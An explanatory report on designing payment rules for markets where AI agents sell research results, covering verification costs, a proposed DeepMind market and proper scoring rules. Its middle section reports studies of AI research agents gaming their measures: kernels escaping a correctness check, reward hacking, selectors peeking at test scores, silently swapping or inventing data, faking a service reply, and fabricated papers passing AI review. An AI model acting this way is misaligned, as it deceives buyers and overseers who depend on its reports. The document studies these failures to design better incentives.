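# Incentive design for markets where AI agents produce and sell research results

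## What is a market for AI-made research, and why is honesty hard to pay for?

In a market for AI-made research, AI agents produce findings and offer them for sale. An agent here is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. Some agents now attempt whole studies, which involves choosing a question, writing the code, running the experiment and drafting the paper. Incentive design, a part of economics, concerns the rules under which people and firms earn money. In this market, the aim is to find rules that let a seller earn more from true findings than from false ones that look true.

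AI agents can now easily produce papers that look like real findings. Such a paper can rest on an invented citation, a weak comparison or one lucky run out of many, and a reader may not be able to tell from the text. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

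### What is for sale, and who takes part

A seller might offer a proof of a theorem, a measured effect (a compound slows an enzyme by a third), a flaw in a piece of software, a forecast, or a replication, which is a new run of someone else's study to see whether the finding holds. Even a failed experiment can be sold, because knowing about it can save another laboratory from repeating it. In each case, the seller is offering a claim, meaning a statement that some test could support or refute.

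The seller is the agent together with the person or firm that runs it and receives the money. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, treats the two separately because an agent can misread what its owner wants. The distinction matters less to a buyer, because the owner collects the payment either way. The buyer may be a funder, a company or another agent. A checker is a person, agent or program that earns a fee for testing a claim independently of its seller. The operator runs the market. It keeps the records, holds the money and assigns the checkers.

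### One claim, from offer to payment

Suppose a grain storage company wants to control a mould. A seller's agent reads the literature on plant compounds, orders a small trial from an automated laboratory, and offers to sell for $5,000 the claim that compound K, at a stated dose, cuts the mould's growth by at least 30% over 14 days. The market operator records the wording and date so that neither side can alter them later. It then sends the claim to a second laboratory, which repeats the trial for a fee of $4,000. If growth falls by 30% or more, the operator releases the $5,000. The event that determines the payment is called the settlement, which in this case is the second laboratory's result.

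The seller knows things about compound K that the buyer does not. For example, the agent may have tried forty compounds and reported the one that happened to do well. A buyer who cannot tell good claims from bad will offer only an average price, and sellers whose work costs more than that will leave. Economists call this adverse selection. Used cars are the textbook case, and Shahidi and colleagues list them among the markets where one side knows more than the other.

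The buyer also cannot see how hard the seller worked. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and they look for a contract that makes shirking unprofitable. An example with invented numbers shows how difficult that is. Careful work on a claim costs the seller $3,000 and produces a true claim 80% of the time, while careless work costs $200 and produces a true claim 20% of the time. The careless seller advertises its claims as being as sound as the careful seller's.

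If the buyer pays $5,000 on delivery, the careful seller makes $2,000 and the careless one $4,800. If the buyer pays only after a successful replication, and replication never errs, the careful seller expects 0.8 × $5,000 − $3,000 = $1,000 and the careless one 0.2 × $5,000 − $200 = $800. The careful seller now earns more per claim, but a careless seller can produce fifteen claims for the $3,000 that one careful claim costs. On average three of them will pass, for an expected profit of $12,000. The buyer then pays $60,000 for fifteen replications and an expected $15,000 for the claims that pass. That comes to $25,000 per true finding, compared with $10,000 from the careful seller.

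One attraction of AI agents, according to Shahidi and colleagues, is that they can persist through repeated failures far more cheaply than people can. In a market for findings, this persistence also gives a seller more attempts to choose from. The buyer would be better off if sellers stated the chance that each claim would pass and had a reason to state it truthfully, because it could then spend its $4,000 only on claims worth testing.

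### What it costs to check

The outcome in the example depends on the $4,000 cost of checking the result. For some kinds of result, checking costs almost nothing, and for others it costs more than a seller could hope to earn. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can verify a candidate at negligible cost and often at once, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The table covers the range between them, ordered roughly from least to most expensive to check.

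| Kind of result | What settles it | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program such as Lean | Negligible, often immediate |
| Faster algorithm | Running it against a fixed test | Small, often immediate |
| Software flaw | Running the attack on a copy of the software | Small, usually hours or days |
| Forecast | The event itself | Almost free, but nobody can shorten the wait |
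| Machine-learning experiment | Running the code again with new random seeds | Computing time, from minutes to weeks |
| New material | Making it and measuring it | Laboratory time and sometimes scarce ingredients |
| Crop trait | Field trials in several climates | One or more growing seasons |
| Clinical effect | Randomised trials in patients | Years, and very large sums |

A result that costs little to check may still cost a great deal to produce. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium problems in mathematics, which took a large and expensive deployment of the most advanced models. For drugs, at the other end of the table, the paper cites an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring one new drug to market, and a long-run trend of inflation-adjusted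 development costs doubling about every nine years. Faster agents do not help much there, because a treatment for a chronic disease needs years of follow-up however quickly it was devised.

Cheap checks exist for the lower rows as well, but they are weak. Ding and colleagues rank kinds of evidence by strength, with formal verifiers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and language models' opinions near the bottom. Asking a model whether a chemistry result is right costs pennies, but the developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow tried this with GPT-4 and reported that it could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. The results of physical tests can also be disputed. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, and other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

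The calculation for compound K assumed that replication never gives a wrong result. This is nearly true of a proof checker, but least true of the most expensive tests. As Tomašev and colleagues note, an experiment can fail because of trace impurities, drifting equipment or a subtle mistake in method, so a seller with a true claim can lose its payment through no fault of its own. A seller who expects this will ask for a higher price or stay out of the market.

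### The proposal from Google DeepMind

In September 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the fullest design for such a market. They start from the claim that research is now limited by how fast hypotheses can be checked. The cost of producing another hypothesis is approaching zero, they argue, but tests use laboratory time, materials and patients, whose supply grows slowly. Producing more hypotheses then only adds to the backlog of untested ones.

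Tomašev and colleagues consider two ways for agents to avoid the queue for real experiments and find both too narrow. Agents could mine existing data, such as health records, but those data mostly show correlations, not causes. They could also test ideas in simulations, but simulations are approximations, and agents are good at finding flaws that give a high score without a real result. Tomašev and colleagues would still use both methods to screen ideas before real experiments.

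The bottleneck is tighter in some fields than in others, and this may change. They give the counterexample of genome sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and they expect robotic laboratories to do something similar for parts of chemistry and biology. The premise that production is nearly free also fits ideas better than finished results, as the bill for Navier–Stokes shows. The bottleneck is hard to dispute, though, in medicine and in most work that needs a laboratory.

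Their market takes an idea through four stages, which compound K can illustrate. In the first, called anchoring, the seller's agent computes a cryptographic hash of its prompt, working context and experimental plan before showing the idea to anyone, and stores the hash on a ledger that nobody can edit. A hash is a short string that changes if any character of the original changes, so the entry proves what the seller had and when, without disclosing it.

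Next, forecasting agents evaluate the plan for compound K. These independent AI critics bet computing credits or tokens on whether the plan is sound and feasible. Critics who turn out to be wrong lose the amount they bet, called a stake. Together, the bets set a price for the untested idea.

In the third stage, trade, the idea becomes a digital token that carries intellectual property rights. A laboratory with robots but few ideas of its own can buy a share. In the last stage, payout on validation, a smart contract sends royalties to the seller once a physical test confirms the effect. A smart contract is a program that releases money when a set condition is met.

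The fourth stage makes the seller's income depend on whether the claim is true, but trading in the third stage can weaken that link. A seller who sells most of its rights then is paid before anyone has tested the mould, and the buyer has to depend on how accurately the critics forecast. Tomašev and colleagues mention fractional licences and continuing royalties, which would keep some of the seller's income at risk, but they don't set a minimum share that the seller must keep.

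Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge two other weak points. One party could run many critics under false names, known as Sybil identities, and bid up its own idea. To counter this, they propose identity checks by institutions, stakes, and votes weighted by reputation. The other weak point is the "oracle problem": a smart contract cannot observe a mouldy grain sample, so somebody has to report the result, and that person may lie. They propose laboratory instruments that sign each measurement cryptographically. A signature shows which machine produced a reading but not what was in the dish, and they accept that the market would need further monitoring of the sensors and of where the samples came from.

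Other parts of the design include an escrow that holds back some of a seller's royalties until an independent laboratory reproduces the finding, and a registry for failed experiments. The registry faces the old problem that buyers cannot value information before seeing it and need not pay for it afterwards. The design leaves open who the operator would be, which could be a public blockchain or a closed network that research institutions, funders and regulators run together.

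Tomašev and colleagues propose these four stages but report no trial of them. They do not say how large the stakes or fees would have to be for honest work to pay better than dishonest work.

### What buyers can already pay for

Simpler services are on sale now, and the best documented is Kosmos, from Edison Scientific. The customer supplies a data set and a question. The original version, from November 2025, then works for up to 12 hours, and on average runs 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It produces three or four reports in which every statement cites a publication or analysis code.

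In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested their AI system's accuracy by giving expert scientists 102 statements from three reports that the team considered representative. The experts did not see the code or papers behind the statements. They upheld 79.4% overall, including 85.5% of statements from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature and 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. The last rate is imprecise because it rests on only 19 statements, of which the experts upheld 11 (a 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%). It is still the most worrying of the three, because customers buy a report largely to learn what the data mean.

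Kosmos cost $200 a run at launch, which Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* described as a heavy discount. A later subscription, listed on the company's page *Get Edison*, gave 650 credits a month for $200, enough for three runs. In May 2026 the company replaced the original version with a more conversational one, which several drug companies already use, according to *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026). *Building AI-Native Biopharma* (Rodriques, 2026) invited applications for access, closed the founding subscription to new customers and promised new plans within months, but gave no price. The accuracy figures are for the original version, which remained on the company's list of agents, Edison Labs' *Agents*, at 200 credits a run.

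The customer pays for the run whether the report is right or wrong. No checker tests the report and no settlement follows, so the seller's incentive to be honest comes from its reputation and the customer's ability to trace each statement to its source. Tracing takes time. At the rates Mitchener and colleagues assume, 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis, a person would need about four months to redo everything in one $200 run. Edison warns that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and says it runs Kosmos several times on one objective. Repeated runs are sensible if the customer sees all the reports, but a customer who resold only the best of them would be in the same position as the seller with forty compounds.

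Anthropic sells research help by the seat. Its Claude Science application runs analyses and searches databases. As a promotion, the *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers verified research groups free standard seats and premium seats at $15 a month for a year. Here too, customers pay for work, whether or not the result is true.

General marketplaces where agents hire other agents have also opened. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one on 30 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). It builds on technology that gives agents digital wallets and lasting identities. A research agent could use such a service to buy data sets or forecasts from other agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that someone then has to track which sources the agent bought, which model drew which conclusion, and what evidence supports the final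 recommendation. In *Diagon* (2026), an experimental labour market for agents, the customer inspects the finished work before deciding whether to pay the full winning bid or as little as half of it.

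## How do AI research agents game the measures they are paid on?

A customer who inspects finished work before paying, as in Diagon, must judge it by a test score, the results the seller chose to show, the written report, or a reviewer's opinion. AI agents have produced impressive versions of all four with no sound research behind them. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

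Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where an agent can run a whole experiment on a computer. The agents in these studies worked towards scores, finished reports or reviewers' grades. Nobody paid for their results, but a careless buyer might pay for any of the three.

### Flaws in the test

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's arithmetic on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In each round, a language model wrote variants of a kernel, an evaluation program checked their output and timed them, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round.

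Outsiders tried the kernels within days, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025). Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle mistake in Sakana's code and said that two benchmark runs with wildly different results should have made the company stop and think. Sakana then admitted that some kernels had escaped the correctness check through "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", as quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to pupils marking their own homework.

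Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at Sakana meant to deceive. The search kept whatever scored well, and a kernel that escaped the correctness check could score very well. But a buyer who had agreed to pay for each speed-up measured by Sakana's evaluation program would still have paid for worthless kernels. Outsiders caught the error because they had the kernels and could time them themselves.

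Loopholes in benchmarks for GPU kernels are hard to close. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana, 2025) reports that existing benchmarks had exploitable loopholes, and introduces a new one that tests kernels under more varied conditions. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which built one of the existing benchmarks, reports in *KernelBench v0.1* that new exploits appear even after it patches the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect.

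Reward hacking also occurs in other research tasks. In 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking in 30.4% of its runs of OpenAI's o3 model on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR had built RE-Bench to measure skill and did not plant opportunities to cheat. Stronger models have since replaced o3, so the rate is out of date. In one task, the agent has to speed up a training program while ending with nearly the same trained model, and it can cheat by copying a finished model. According to a blog post by BlueDot, a training organisation, that attempted to reproduce the measurement, METR looked for abnormally high scores and used classifiers and a language model as judge.

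Secret tests give a cleaner measurement. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, covers thousands of runs by three frontier models in five agent set-ups. The agents improved their code against a stand-in for the real goal, and the researchers scored it on a separate, hidden set of real tasks. If the visible score rises and the hidden one does not, the agent has probably exploited the test. A buyer can likewise base payment on tests the seller has never seen. NIST, the US standards agency, considers the problem particularly acute for agents that can run code or reach the internet, and a research agent usually needs to do both.

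### The choice of results

Hidden tests don't help if the seller can run many experiments and show only the best one. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) audited Agent Laboratory and Sakana's The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task and write a paper about it. They ran both with the default language models, except that o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2. They invented a problem that no model could have seen in training, in which the systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others.

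Machine-learning researchers normally set some data aside as a test set and use it once, at the end. If they try many methods on the test set and report the winner, the reported score overstates how good that method is, because part of its lead is luck. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and picked five experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on every measure. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results (which come before the final test) had the worst test score. They had each system's own selection program choose which experiment to report, 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

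| Experiment chosen for the report | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before the final test | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst before the final test | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A selector that ignored the test set would have chosen the same candidates whether or not the test scores were reversed. These selectors chose differently because each system shows the test scores to the language model that grades the candidates. The reversed scores were artificial, but everyone who uses either system gets the same selector that was tested. Developers could fix this by withholding the test scores from the model, though a seller whose income rises with the reported score has little reason to ask for that.

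Luo and colleagues also tested whether AI research systems choose datasets and metrics that make their work look better, with mixed results. They offered each system 20 datasets of graded difficulty under meaningless names and asked it to pick four. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the difficulty levels until the researchers listed the best previous score on each dataset. The easiest group then made up 47% of its choices, up from 18%. Agent Laboratory chose arbitrarily, which is poor research but earns the seller nothing. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. When the researchers listed one of two equally valid metrics first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, even where the other would have looked better.

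### The written account

A report can also misdescribe the experiment behind it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples without telling the systems, so no honest method could score much above 80% or 70%. According to the run-by-run records in an earlier version of the paper, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs without having looked at the test answers. In five runs, including those three, it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it made itself, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory replaced the data in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither replacement. The reason recorded in its log for one of them was faster prototyping.

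*Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes agents that silently shrink datasets, cut training short, or replace a failed component with one that looks up the answer. The code runs without errors, but the experiment does not support the conclusion.

Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, tested what agents do when they cannot honestly finish a task. They wrote 33 research tasks, each with a hidden obstacle, such as a data file with column headings but no data, and gave every task to seven models: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT 5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi 2.5 Pro, GLM 5 Pro and Qwen3.5. The right response was to stop and explain. The researchers found outright misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%). Claude had the fewest cases, with one in 33 runs, and Kimi had the most, with twelve. Including runs with flawed methods but no misconduct raises the share to 34.2%. The researchers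 graded the runs themselves and did not measure how closely they agreed.

In its one failure, Claude invented results from an empty file of sensor readings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

These tasks were traps, and the standing instructions also forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Yang and colleagues reran the three missing-data tasks with and without those instructions, three times per task for each model in each condition. Agents completed the report with made-up data in 36 of 63 runs with the instructions and 35 of 63 without them. These counts do not fit easily with the abstract's claim that all seven models made up data in these tasks. The instructions made a larger difference to disclosure, with agents hiding the invention in 13 runs with them (20.6%) and two without them (3.2%). A buyer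 who pays only for finished reports gives sellers a reason to write such instructions.

Many failures in ordinary use are cruder. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had the first AI Scientist, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, research how to make recommender systems use less energy. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Another reported better accuracy but used more computing power, although it was meant to reduce energy use. Some manuscripts lacked figures or repeated whole sections, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Several contained invented numbers, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, report that four of the seven manuscripts had incorrect or invented results. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research in which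 80% of the agents' results were fabricated or invalid, although its makers were not looking for dishonesty.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the system Beel and colleagues tested wrote a manuscript that passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This is real progress only if the reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

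### The reviewer

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, and had three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) review them. They set the pass mark by running the reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and choosing the score at which the share of papers accepted came closest to the conference's own rate of 31.7%. At that mark the AI reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the writing agent presented them, so the fakes did at least as well as real submissions. Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements did best. The study's headline acceptance rate of 82% is for these papers at a slightly lower pass mark.

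At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, again depending on the presentation. But the concern often had no effect on the score. The most suspicious reviewer, o3, still gave a passing score to between a quarter and a half of the papers it flagged.

Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication in 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The most accurate detector was o3, which classified 67% of papers correctly when it also wrote a review. No other combination of model and instructions exceeded 57%, and guessing would give 50%.

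The researchers designed this study to make reviewers fail, and the reviewers could read only the paper. But the study was in one respect easier on reviewers than a market might be, because the writing agent knew nothing about them and got no second attempt. A seller in a market could read the reviews, revise and resubmit. The first AI Scientist produced papers for only $6 to $15 each. Liu and colleagues, who model how authors and AI reviewers adapt to each other, also cite evidence that changing a paper's rhetoric can change its AI review score even when the content stays the same.

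Reviewing models also have trouble with honest mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to force a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Newer models probably do better, but a fabricated table whose numbers agree with each other may contain no error that any reader could find.

### What workflow files add

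An auditor detects faults more accurately with the agent's code, logs and intermediate results than with the paper alone. Luo and colleagues assembled research projects, half of which had a fault, and asked a language model to identify the faulty ones. It was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with the code and logs.

The other reported statistics imply that, from the paper alone, the auditor caught roughly a third of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean ones. With the files, it caught nearly four in five and wrongly flagged about one in six. This is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The auditor had instructions tailored to each type of fault, and the researchers had planted all the cases of leaked test data and misused metrics. The biased choices of dataset and of which run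 to report had arisen naturally.

Because the auditor wrongly flags one in six sound claims, most of its flags could be false in a market where most sellers are honest. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are faulty. The auditor would flag about 80 of those and about 150 of the 900 sound ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A flag this unreliable is a good reason to rerun the experiment but weak grounds for confiscating the seller's stake.

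The files an auditor checks also have to be genuine. In one SciIntegrity-Bench task, the instructions required an outside service that Qwen3.5 could not access. It made up the service's reply, including a plausible message number and usage statistics, and reported its analysis as if the call had gone through. An auditor who trusted that record would have found nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues tried to automate their own grading with a checklist for each task and, in some trials, the full record of the run, but accuracy stayed below 85%.

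A market operator could reduce this risk by running the seller's agent on its own computers and keeping the log itself. The hash in the Google DeepMind proposal would not be enough, because it fixes what the seller planned but does not record what the agent did next. Hosting the agent costs money, and some sellers will refuse to expose a proprietary system. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined came without such logs.

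### Which failures can a payment rule reach?

Money influences the person or firm that owns the agent, so the effect of a payment rule depends on what the owner knows and can change. Deliberate fabrication is the simplest case. An owner who knows that a claim is false will weigh the price against the chance that a checker exposes it, and a buyer can remove most of the gain by waiting for an independent replication before paying. None of these studies measured how often sellers try to sell fabricated results. *BadScientist* measures how successful they might be if payment depended on an AI reviewer's verdict.

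Optimisation pressure, as in the CUDA case, is harder to deal with because payment adds to it. Suppose honest work costs $3,000 and passes a flawed test 60% of the time, while an exploit costs $50 and passes 95% of the time. At a price of $5,000, the honest seller breaks even on average and the exploit earns $4,700. If the buyer doubles the price to attract better work, the honest seller averages $3,000 and the exploit $9,450, which widens the gap to $6,450. Raising the price increases this gap as long as the exploit passes more often, so the buyer has to repair or replace the test.

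Payment affects plain error only indirectly. A seller paid on delivery loses nothing by sending a manuscript with "Conclusions Here" in it. If the seller is paid only after a replication, errors reduce its income, so it has a reason to read the work first. It can also change the agent's instructions, which in the missing-data tasks made most of the difference to whether the agent admitted what it had done. A buyer can encourage such admissions by paying a fee for a documented report that the task was impossible, but the fee has to be small enough that sellers don't give up just to collect it.

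Changing the instructions did not stop the agents from making up data. A seller who rents a model cannot retrain it but can choose a different one. One model committed misconduct in 1 of 33 tasks and another in 12, so a seller who bears the cost of fabricated results has good reason to compare models.

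## How can a payment rule make an honest probability the best report?

The owner of a research agent can read its logs, count its failed runs and look up how its earlier claims fared, so the owner may have a fair idea of how likely a new claim is to replicate. A buyer would like to know that probability before spending $4,000 on a second laboratory. Suppose the buyer pays $76 for every claim that the seller labels "confident" and nothing for the rest. A seller then earns $76 with the label and nothing without it, whether it gives its claim a 60% chance of replicating or a 5% chance. Sellers will therefore label every claim "confident", and the buyer will learn nothing from the label.

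A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. The seller states the probability that its claim will replicate, and its payment depends on that number and on whether the claim does replicate. The rule is designed so that the seller expects to earn the most by stating the probability it believes.

### The definition and two standard rules

Write x = 1 if the claim replicates and x = 0 if it does not, and let r be the probability that the seller reports. A scoring rule fixes two payments in advance for every possible report: S(r, 1) if the claim replicates and S(r, 0) if it fails. A seller who believes the probability is p, and reports r, expects to earn

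p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if no report earns more on average than the honest report, r = p, whatever p is. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less. A fixed fee for any report is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the seller no reason to think about which number to send.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example, the quadratic rule, in 1950. With a top payment of $100, the seller earns 100 × [1 − (x − r)²]. The table shows what a seller who believes the probability is 0.6 earns from different reports.

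| Reported probability | Payment if the claim replicates | Payment if it fails | Average payment at a belief of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| 0.60 | $84.00 | $64.00 | $76.00 |
| 0.75 | $93.75 | $43.75 | $73.75 |
| 0.95 | $99.75 | $9.75 | $63.75 |
| 1.00 | $100.00 | $0.00 | $60.00 |

Raising the report from 0.60 to 0.95 adds $15.75 if the claim replicates but loses $54.25 if it fails, so a seller who believes the probability of replication is 0.6 would lose money on average. An honest report pays best at every belief, because the average payment is 100 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²], where p is the seller's belief and r is the report. The seller controls only the last term, which is zero when r = p. Exaggerating by 35 percentage points costs $12.25 on average, and exaggerating by five points costs 25 cents.

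Some payment rules look just as fair but don't make honesty the best report. Suppose a seller who reported probability r earned $100 × r if the claim replicated and $100 × (1 − r) if it did not. A seller who believed the probability was 0.6 would earn $52 on average by reporting 0.6 and $60 by reporting 1. *ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of course slides on experimental economics, shows that under this linear rule the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it.

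An honest report can also be wrong. Suppose an agent believes that each of its claims has a 95% chance of replicating, but only 60% of them do. It expects $95.25 per claim and gets $63.75 on average. Its owner earns $12.25 less per claim than a seller who knows the true rate, and so has a reason to compare past reports with results and correct the agent's overconfidence.

The main alternative is the logarithmic rule, which dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the seller gave to the actual outcome, so a report of r scores ln r if the claim replicates and ln(1 − r) if it fails. These scores are never positive, so a buyer would normally add a fixed sum. If the buyer pays $100 plus $50 times the score, a report of 0.6 earns $74.46 if the claim replicates and $54.19 if it fails. A report of 0.95 earns $97.44 if the claim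 replicates but costs the seller $49.79 if it fails. At 0.99 a failure costs about $130, and a failed report of certainty would cost an infinite amount. The operator therefore has to take a deposit or forbid reports very close to 0 and 1.

In return, the logarithmic rule distinguishes much better between near-certain probabilities. A seller who believes 0.99 and reports 0.999 loses less than one cent on average under the quadratic rule, but about 70 cents under this logarithmic one. Some betting markets use the logarithmic rule to set their prices.

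### Why these rules work

Both rules belong to one large family. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy described the family for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and later authors extended the result. Savage made it a foundation of the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous general version. For a yes-or-no settlement, leaving aside some technical exceptions, every proper rule has the form

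S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r × G′(r)

where G is a convex function and G′ is its slope. A convex curve bends upwards or runs straight, so it never dips below any of its tangents. The height G(p) is the amount that an honest seller with belief p expects to earn.

Healy explains the reason with a menu of bets. One bet pays $100 if the claim replicates, and another pays $100 if it fails. On a graph of expected payment against the seller's belief that the claim will replicate, each bet is a straight line. The two lines cross at 0.5, so the seller's choice reveals only whether its belief is above or below 0.5. If the buyer adds a guaranteed $75 to the menu, sellers with beliefs between 0.25 and 0.75 will take it, and the choice sorts beliefs into three groups. Adding more bets makes the groups narrower. With a suitable bet for every probability, the choice reveals the seller's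 exact belief.

The upper edge of all these lines is the curve G. If reporting r means choosing the line that touches the curve at r, a seller with belief p does best by reporting p, because no other tangent rises above the curve there. Any convex curve therefore yields a proper rule. Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex curve, because an honest seller's expected payment at each belief is the highest of a set of straight lines, and the upper edge of such a set is always convex.

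The quadratic rule comes from G(p) = 100 × (1 − p + p²). At 0.6 the curve has a height of 76 and a slope of 20, so its tangent there reaches 84 at a belief of 1 and 64 at a belief of 0, which are the two payments in the table. The tangent at 0.95 is much steeper, and its height at a belief of 0.6 is only 63.75.

A buyer can choose where the curve bends most, which is where a small misreport most reduces the seller's expected payment. A buyer who will pay for a replication only if the chance of success exceeds 40% might want the sharpest bend around 0.4, since small errors near 0.9 would not change its decision. Gneiting and Raftery describe this link between a rule and the decisions that depend on the forecast. The quadratic curve bends equally everywhere, so a small misreport reduces expected payment by the same amount whatever the seller believes. Healy shows that every other rule with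 the same range of payments has some belief at which the reduction is smaller.

The payment depends on how well the seller predicts the settlement, not on the value of the finding. A seller who honestly reports 0.05 on a worthless claim expects $95.25, which is more than the $76 expected from an honest report of 0.6 on a promising claim. The buyer therefore has to choose which claims to score. It also cannot rank sellers by their average scores unless they all report on the same claims, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. Weather forecasters often correct for this with a skill score, which expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. But a skill score is generally not proper, even when it is based on a proper rule.

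### How the same rule pays for effort

The seller can also spend money to improve its belief before it reports. Suppose it gives compound K a 50% chance and so expects $75. A further test would move its belief to 90% or 10%, with equal chances. Either way, an honest report would then earn $91 on average. The test raises the seller's expected payment by $16, so the seller runs it only if it costs less than that.

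Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call this increase the information gain. It equals the average height of G at the beliefs the test may produce, minus the height of G at the starting belief. The gain is never negative because G is convex, the same property that makes an honest report the best one.

Under the quadratic rule, the gain from a test is $100 times the variance of the seller's belief after the test. A test that moves the belief by 0.4 in either direction is worth $16, while one that moves it by 0.1 is worth only $1. A test that settled the question would be worth $25 to a seller starting from a belief of 0.5 but only $9 to one starting from 0.9, so a seller has little reason to recheck a claim that already seems likely to be true.

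To pay for a costlier test, the buyer can multiply every payment by the same number. The best report stays the same, and the seller's expected gain from running the test grows in proportion. If the test is a $400 pilot trial, payments must be at least 25 times as large. At 25 times, the maximum payment is $2,500, and a seller that runs the trial expects to be paid $2,275. The seller could have collected $1,875 by reporting 0.5 without running anything, so most of the payment is not for work. The buyer could deduct a fixed sum from every payment without changing the incentives, but a seller whose confident report turned out wrong might then owe money.

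### Getting more work from a limited budget

For any payment rule under which the seller always has a best report, some proper rule leads to the same payments, as Liu and Saona (2026) explain in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. The buyer therefore loses nothing by considering only proper rules when looking for the one that gives the seller the most reason to work.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) carried out this search in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* for payments between zero and a cap. The best curve is a V with its tip at the seller's belief before doing any work. With a starting belief of 0.5 and a cap of $100, the seller bets for or against replication and earns $100 if it is right. It expects to earn $50 without the test and $90 with it, so the test is worth $40 to the seller, compared with $16 under the quadratic rule. For the $400 trial, the buyer can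 lower the maximum payment from $2,500 to $1,000 and the average payment from $2,275 to $900.

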